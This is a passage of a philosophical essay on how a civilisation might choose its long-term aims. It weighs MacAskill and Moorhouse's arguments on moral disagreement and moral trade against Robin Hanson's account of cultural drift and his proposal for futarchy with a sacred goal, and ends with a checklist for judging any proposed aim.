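People around the world agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for many purposes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to disagree more once they have enough of them. For example, a life designed for as much pleasure as possible might become an unchanging state of bliss with hardly any desires. Someone who values the satisfaction of desires would find that life almost empty. Much of the present agreement may also be the result of pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president received a revelation during a long dispute with the American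 government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have hardly begun to reflect, so even views that are close now may end up far apart after much more reflection. The views of people who can redesign their own minds, and who take advice from different AI systems, could diverge even further.

Past moral progress is not much better evidence. Our values come from the changes we call progress, so naturally we approve of those changes. Many reforms also succeeded because the victims could protest and strike. Chickens, of which people kill about 200 million a day, can't do either, and future engineers might design artificial minds that never complain.

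MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people might not agree on a final aim even if moral realism is true and everyone is looking for the same facts. The truth might be so alien that people would avoid learning it, or would learn it and not act on it. If realism is false, they see no reason for people to settle on the same details. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Better advice might not help, because people often want advice on how to get what they already want. Politicians, for instance, tend to pick advisers who share their outlook.

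This is a strong case against expecting everyone to find the same best future, but a weaker one against waiting, because MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard. Under that standard, a small disagreement about the ideal can lose most of the future's value. People who would be content with peace, freedom and a good life for everyone need to agree on much less.

### Trading instead of agreeing

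People who never agree may still make deals. Suppose Bob doesn't mind littering but hates to see people throw away recyclable glass, while Annie hates littering but doesn't mind if people throw away the glass. If Bob stops littering and Annie starts recycling, each thinks the world has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this moral trade, and they think it is the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. In their largest-scale example, most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a minority want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted.

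In the waiting example, suppose a deal could satisfy each aim 90% as well as devoting the whole civilisation to it would. The future would then be worth 90 whichever aim is right. This is better than waiting, which is worth 72, and nobody has to discover which aim is right. But if the two aims need the same resources, and half the resources would satisfy each aim only half as well, the deal is worth 50, the same as committing to one aim at random.

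How much people can gain from a deal does not depend on how similar their values sound. Two groups that each want to fill the world with temples to a different god have little to offer each other, and either might gain more from a deal with a group that mainly wants to protect forests. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* mentions two views that matter for any aim of survival. On the "humanity forever" view, a great future must be recognisably human in its values, while supporters of a "worthy successor" expect it to be radically different. The two sides might compromise by letting different successors live in different places, unless each thinks the other's successors are a threat.

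Threats are the main danger in a world of bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can extort money from him by threatening to mistreat animals. Suppose 5% of resources go into carrying out such threats, and these resources do ten times as much harm as the good they would otherwise have done. The deal worth 90 would then produce 85.5 of good and 45 of harm, leaving about 40, which is worse than tossing a coin between the two aims. Trade also works badly when a few people hold all the power, because they may all lack the right values, and when a majority can ban whatever a minority cares about.

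Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" resembles trade on the scale of communities. Many communities pursue different ideals, people may leave any of them, and none may impose its ideal on the rest. MacAskill counts this as a possible viatopia, along with Scott Alexander's similar "Archipelago", and hopes that free movement would let the best societies win. The advantage of this arrangement over a long debate is that people can see how an ideal works before they accept it.

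But migration measures only some of what matters. People may move for higher wages, and a pleasant city with few children may depend on towns elsewhere to raise its future workers. Animals cannot leave a farm, and nobody can move away from a global catastrophe. The communities would also need some common authority to protect the right to leave and to stop one community from conquering the others. That authority would be weaker than Hanson's world government, but it would still have to decide which experiments are too dangerous to allow.

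### Whether waiting is already an aim

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. One person may help the poor because she thinks it best, and carry on even if she learns that something else is better. Another may want to do whatever is best, and change her plans when she learns what that is. A proposal to wait and find out what is best appeals mainly to people of the second kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few people are like this, since most have things they like and want more of them.

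So a civilisation that waits does have an aim, which is to acquire the right final aim. Schmidtz would call this a maieutic end, like Kate's wish to find a career. Waiting requires less agreement than choosing knowledge or preservation, because people who favour either can accept a short wait in the hope that the decision will go their way.

Putting off the choice of a final aim favours some aims over others. Every year that people go on having children sets back a sect that wants humanity to die out peacefully. A town whose wooden temples are rotting cannot put off deciding whether to repair them. A plan for delay also has to protect people's safety and their freedom to argue, and someone who thinks God has already revealed the right aim will see no reason to put either ahead of that aim.

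Waiting can also become a final aim without anyone choosing it. Stocker asks why people who had spent 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would ever want to stop. A reader who commented on MacAskill's essay welcomes the idea, and suggests that a society should treat every answer as provisional, even aeons from now. A civilisation can act on provisional answers, but if it refuses to act until it is certain, it resembles the agent in Gallow's game that never takes a prize. The game leaves out the ordinary life that the civilisation would have in the meantime. Some 400 generations would live and die over 10,000 years, and if they lived well, much less would be lost by waiting than the game suggests.

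At some point, further study usually stops being worth the risk. Suppose each century of study halves the chance of choosing the wrong aim, which starts at 50%, but adds a 5% risk of catastrophe.

| Centuries of waiting | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of then choosing the right aim | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50.0 |
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 71.3 |
| 2 | 90% | 87.5% | 79.0 |
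| 3 | 86% | 93.8% | 80.4 |
| 4 | 81% | 96.9% | 78.9 |

On these figures, the civilisation should choose after three centuries, although it would still have about a 6% chance of being wrong. In practice nobody can observe that chance, so the drafter has to tie the end of the wait to something people can see. She might have the ban on irreversible steps expire every fifty years unless a large majority renews it. A small group could then end the pause but could not prolong it, which addresses Hanson's fear that it would last forever. However, the ban might expire during a bad decade, when people are least fit to choose.

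## Adopting an aim without proof and keeping it open to correction

A civilisation that postpones choosing its aim relies on later people being at least as fit to choose as those who postponed. Robin Hanson, who also has other objections to the long reflection, doubts that they would be. He thinks modern societies are losing the values that keep them going, and that ours will probably decline within the next two centuries unless somebody intervenes. A drafter who agrees can't wait for proof that an aim is right, so she has to adopt a provisional one and leave people able to correct it.

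### How values could decay

Hanson's diagnosis starts with cultural evolution, in which people copy habits and norms from one another, and groups whose habits suited their circumstances have tended to grow while others shrank. In an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says this process explains humanity's success better than individual intelligence does. It still works well for anything people can vary on their own. A baker can try a new oven, and other bakers will copy her if it saves fuel. But no one can decide alone what age is respectable for marriage, or how much attention parents owe a child. A whole society shares such norms, so they improve mainly when societies with better norms outlast those with worse ones. Hanson thinks four conditions for this have all deteriorated.

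| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, whose elites increasingly share one culture |
| What happens to a culture with harmful norms | Famine, disease or war often finishes it off | Wealth and peace protect it, and low birth rates shrink it only slowly |
| Time in which the world economy doubles | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
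| How people treat their own norms | They try to keep them | Many admire activists who change them |

He compares a culture to a car on a winding road. These changes are like driving faster, round sharper bends, in fog.

Hanson calls the result cultural drift, a term he uses in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* for any change that comes neither from selection nor from a built-in response that selection shaped earlier. Drift can occasionally improve a culture, but he sees no reason to expect a thousand such changes to improve it overall.

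Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects population to decline first, then the economy and innovation, and finally the liberal attitudes that people adopted partly because liberal societies were so successful. Insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), would then inherit the world. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Hanson fears that humanity will lose open inquiry, democracy and equality between the sexes, perhaps for a very long time, but he doesn't expect it to go extinct.

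### Voting on values and betting on policies

Hanson also doubts that existing governments could reverse the decline. Company heads can fire nearly anyone and have a lot of money at stake, yet two thirds of their attempts to change a company's culture fail, according to his essay *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*. He would therefore first adopt a more competent form of government, which he calls futarchy. Under futarchy, as described in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000), citizens elect representatives who define and measure national welfare, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. A proposal becomes law when the betting clearly favours it.

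Suppose the representatives have defined an index of national welfare that runs from 0 to 100, and an asset pays its owner one cent for every point the index eventually reaches. The asset trades in two markets. Trades in the first are void if the government rejects a certain policy, and trades in the second are void if the government adopts it. If the price settles at 56.8 cents in the first market and 55 cents in the second, traders expect the policy to raise the index by 1.8 points.

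Hanson trusts these prices more than a vote because traders who know nothing tend to lose money and leave. He cites a comparison in which betting markets came closer than major opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections 451 times out of 596. But bets on an election settle within months, while bets on a civilisation's success may take generations. A trader can sell her asset long before then, though its price will depend on what later buyers believe.

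The two prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to the policy's effects. If a government would ration grain only after a failed harvest, traders will expect low welfare whenever it rations, even though rationing helps. A futarchy would need some way to separate the effects of a policy from the effects of the conditions that lead a government to adopt it.

### The sacred goal and its weight

A competent government still needs something to aim at. Hanson thinks people would give up trying to "prevent cultural drift" once it required large sacrifices, but that they are proud to suffer for what they hold sacred and ashamed to abandon it. He therefore wants the index to give a large weight, perhaps 30%, to a sacred long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not achieve. His examples are the date when a million people live in space and the date when humans become immortal. The other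 70% would go to ordinary things such as peace, income, respect and leisure. The Generalist's *Modern meditations* reports that he compares such sacred goals to pyramids and temples, which were also concrete projects that everyone could see.

To work out what a weight of 30% does, suppose the space goal scores 100 if a million people live in space today and loses a point for every five years' wait, so that a wait of 500 years or more scores 0. Traders currently expect a wait of 400 years, which scores 20, and ordinary welfare stands at 70. The index is then

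0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 70 = 55

A new policy would shorten the wait by a century, which raises the goal's score by 20, but its taxes would lower ordinary welfare by 6. The index changes by

0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 6 = +1.8

so the policy becomes law. With a weight of 15% on the goal, the index would fall by 2.1 and the government would reject the same policy. The break-even weight is 6/26, or about 23%.

These results depend on how the representatives turn dates into scores. If the scale covered 1,000 years instead of 500, a century would be worth only 10 points.

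| Weight on the space goal | Change in the index, 500-year scale | Change in the index, 1,000-year scale |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| 23% | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| 30% | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| 50% | +7.0 | +2.0 |

On the longer scale, the policy fails even with a weight of 30%. So if a constitution fixed the weight but let a committee choose the scale, the committee would decide how much the goal counts.

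### Whether an aim chosen for its effects can be final

Hanson says he chose the goal for the effects of pursuing it. He rejects "preserve nature" as the sacred goal because a declining civilisation could still preserve nature. In *Join We Meta Adaptionists*, he makes adaptation his main priority, meaning that a culture should have what it takes to last. He wants this as a way to save as much of his own culture as possible. His final aim therefore seems to be a kind of preservation, with preventing decline and the million settlers as means to it.

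The citizens could still come to want the settlement for its own sake, as Kate did with surgery in Schmidtz's account of maieutic ends. This becomes a problem if the goal stops having the effects they adopted it for. Suppose a government could put a million people in orbit within fifty years, but only by spending so much that it ruined everyone on the ground. Citizens who wanted the settlement as a way to prevent collapse would now oppose it, while those who held it sacred would keep paying for it. Hanson needs most citizens to hold the goal sacred, since others would give up at the first painful tax. He also needs some who remember what the goal was for, so that someone would notice if it stopped serving that purpose.

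The founders could keep their reason for choosing the goal to themselves, but that would deceive the public, and people who found out might lose their reverence for the goal altogether. It would be better to write the reason into the constitution next to the goal. This may make the goal slightly less sacred, but later generations would know when to drop it.

A goal with a target date also has to be replaced once it is met, so the civilisation will need another when the millionth settler arrives. Hanson claims only that a goal with a target date would prevent decline for the next few centuries. The space goal can therefore be final in the sense that people pursue it for its own sake, but it can't settle what a civilisation should ultimately aim at.

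### Whether drift is real, and whether it is bad

Ivan supports much of Hanson's diagnosis but doubts his forecast. Hanson bases his claim that a shrinking population stops innovating on a model by the economist Charles Jones. Ivan's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, points out that Jones wrote that his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Ivan also suggests that machines could do the work of the inventors a smaller population would lack. Hanson accepts that cheap enough human-level AI would keep the economy growing, but thinks machines that learned their values from us could drift too.

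His comparison with companies is also open to question. He says that firms stay in the S&P 500 index of large American companies for less than 20 years, mostly because their cultures go bad. A reader of *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* replies that firms on that list have usually been lucky, and their luck doesn't last. In that case, companies would fall off the list even if their cultures never changed.

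Even if drift is real, a maladaptive change is not always a bad one. A culture is adaptive, roughly, if it and its descendants persist and multiply. If a society stops marrying off girls at fourteen and has fewer children as a result, it has become less adaptive but better. Hanson could accept this and still say that good norms need to survive to do any good. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds something circular in wanting to save parts of a culture that natural selection is removing. This is less circular if the parts one values can be separated from those that make the culture less likely to last. Hanson recommends choosing the few things one values most and combining them with habits that help a people last, so open inquiry might survive in a society with larger families.

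The case for acting on the diagnosis is moderate, because the weakening of selection among cultures is plausible but the dates of the decline are guesswork. It justifies small precautions and experiments more easily than devoting 30% of a civilisation's purpose to the problem.

### Gaming, weights and dissenters

Any measure that determines policy will tempt people to cheat. Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that made a few enormous nails because managers judged it by their weight. A government could similarly meet the space goal with a million frozen embryos, or by counting tourists on census day. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson proposes having several agencies measure welfare separately and using the median result. He also wants the agencies to be independent enough that changes elsewhere in society do not systematically alter their findings.

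Representatives could cheat too, by defining welfare so that it jumps if somebody builds a particular road. Hanson would let courts strike down such definitions. To catch honest mistakes, he proposes a second market, in which traders estimate how a policy would score under the definition in force a year later. If they expect representatives to fix a mistake by then, their bets can block the policy before it does harm. This safeguard works only for errors that people will soon recognise, so it would miss those that take a century to notice.

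Hanson says in *Futarchy Futurism* that futarchy is better at stopping a few large mistakes than at preventing a slow decline caused by many small decisions. Cultural drift, as he describes it, is largely this kind of decline. One answer is to use the market to evaluate general rules instead of single decisions, since traders may be able to detect the effect of a rule governing thousands of schools when they can't detect the effect of a change to one school.

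Hanson suggests that test markets could show which goal and which weight would give the best chance of preventing collapse. They would not show how much ordinary comfort people should give up for that chance. If voters decide, they may not choose anything close to 30%. In *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*, Hanson reports his own online polls, in which the space goal came 18th out of 32 outcomes. The median respondent discounted the future at 2.1% a year, which makes a disaster 200 years away count about 1/64 as much as the same disaster today. The polls had few respondents, but he concludes that values would have to shift a great deal before futarchy had a chance of curing drift. *What "Vote on Values" Actually Does* adds that voting favours the values that spread most easily, whether or not they benefit the civilisation that adopts them.

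People who reject the goal would still have to live under it. Every government taxes people for things they oppose, but this one would also try to change how they marry, work and raise children, because Hanson thinks the norms in these areas have gone wrong. He expects traders to favour the cheapest and least noticeable ways of influencing people, since resentment would make a policy fail. This isn't reassuring, because people can't object to an influence they haven't noticed.

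A reader of *Futarchy Futurism* worries that large organisations would get better advice from these markets than small ones, so power would become more centralised and the variety of cultures would shrink further. In *The End of Culture*, Hanson accepts that he is replacing accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering. If that steering goes wrong, few other cultures may be left to copy. He also recommends trying the system first in companies and cities, which would limit that danger.

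Hanson knows that his proposal is unlikely to succeed. *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals* compares 16 ways drift might end, and his poll respondents rated futarchy with a sacred goal the least likely. He prefers it anyway because he can see how it would work. An authoritarian government might adopt the same goal and only pretend to pursue it. Paying parents to have children, which he also supports, would not repair norms unrelated to birth rates.

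### Several aims with a minimum for each

The weighted index has a fault that better measurement would not fix. It sets no level below which ordinary welfare is too low to sacrifice more of it for the goal. Suppose the government finds two more policies like the first, each of which raises the goal's score by 20 and lowers ordinary welfare by 6. It will adopt all three, because each adds 1.8 points to the index. The index rises from 55 to 60.4, while ordinary welfare falls from 70 to 52.

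A drafter could instead set a minimum level for each aim. A minimum of 60 for ordinary welfare would allow the first policy, which leaves welfare at 64, but rule out the second, which would lower it to 58. She could also limit the risk of extinction per century, require a full record of every living language, and reserve a fixed share of research money for questions with no practical use. Citizens could then use the remaining resources as they liked. This approach suits a civilisation that doesn't know which aim is right, because it would never sacrifice any of them completely.

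Minimum levels cause problems of their own. If the minimum for welfare is 60, a policy that leaves it at 59.9 fails however much good it does. Since nobody can predict welfare exactly, the drafter must also decide how much risk of falling short is acceptable, perhaps 5%. And a war or a drought might push several aims below their minimums at once. She has to say which to restore first, so she can't entirely avoid ranking the aims.

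Minimums also give little direction. A civilisation well above all of them could see its curiosity or birth rate decline for generations before it fell below one. If Hanson is right about drift, it would notice the decline late.

### Constitutional limits and scheduled review

A constitution can limit how people pursue an aim without choosing the aim. It might forbid the government from punishing criticism of the official aim, stopping people from leaving, or doing anything that later generations could not reverse. People who disagree about the aim can often agree on such limits, because each side may one day be the minority. The limits don't supply an aim, so the constitution's drafters would add a provisional one, with fixed dates for reconsidering it.

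An aim's chance of lasting depends heavily on how easily a review can change it. Suppose the space goal will take 300 years, with a review every 25 years, and each review has a 10% chance of abandoning the goal because of a passing mood. The goal then has only a 28% chance of lasting through all twelve reviews (0.9¹²). If two reviews in a row must decide to abandon it, the chance rises to about 90%, provided that the mood at each review is independent of the mood at the others.

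If replacing the goal takes votes against it at two reviews 25 years apart, a lasting change of mind would still succeed, because people would vote against the goal both times. But a civilisation that discovered a disastrous mistake would have to live with it for another 25 years. To avoid this, a drafter could let a single review suspend the goal and require a second to replace it.

Adopting an aim but keeping it open to correction is a compromise between lock-in, where people can't change an aim even when they have good reason to, and drift, where the aim changes without anyone having a good reason to change it. Most protections against one make the other more likely. Hanson is wary of giving governments stronger powers to bind their successors, because these powers would let earlier generations take advantage of later ones.

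Of the three designs, the weighted goal is the best at mobilising people but also the most likely to drive them too far. Minimum levels protect against that, and limits with reviews protect people's ability to change course. If a drafter uses a sacred goal at all, she should combine it with both and start with a small weight that later reviews can raise.

### A checklist for any proposed aim

The following questions apply to any draft, whether it proposes a space settlement, the growth of knowledge or the protection of old cities.

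1. What is measured, and by whom? The draft should name the measure, its scale and the people who compile it. A reviewer can then look for the cheapest way to raise the score without achieving what the founders wanted, such as the million frozen embryos.
2. Who can revise the aim, and how? The draft should say how often reviews take place, what majority they need, and what happens if nobody agrees. People who bear the costs of the aim should have a say, and the officials who benefit from it should not control the review.
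3. What is irreversible? A reviewer should list the steps that later generations could not undo at a price they could bear, and check that each needs more support than an ordinary law. Minimum levels are most important for things nobody can replace.
4. What evidence would count against the aim? If the founders chose it for its effects, they should name those effects and say what failure would look like. For the space goal, it would be strong evidence if the expected date kept getting closer while birth rates, research and public trust all went on falling. If people hold the aim for its own sake, the evidence might be that they no longer endorse it when they are well informed and free to disagree.
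5. How would lock-in or drift show? Signs of lock-in include reviews that always end the same way, critics who lose their jobs, and costs of changing course that grow every decade. Signs of drift include official words that change their meaning, budgets that move without a vote, and a score that rises while fewer and fewer people can say what it was supposed to measure.
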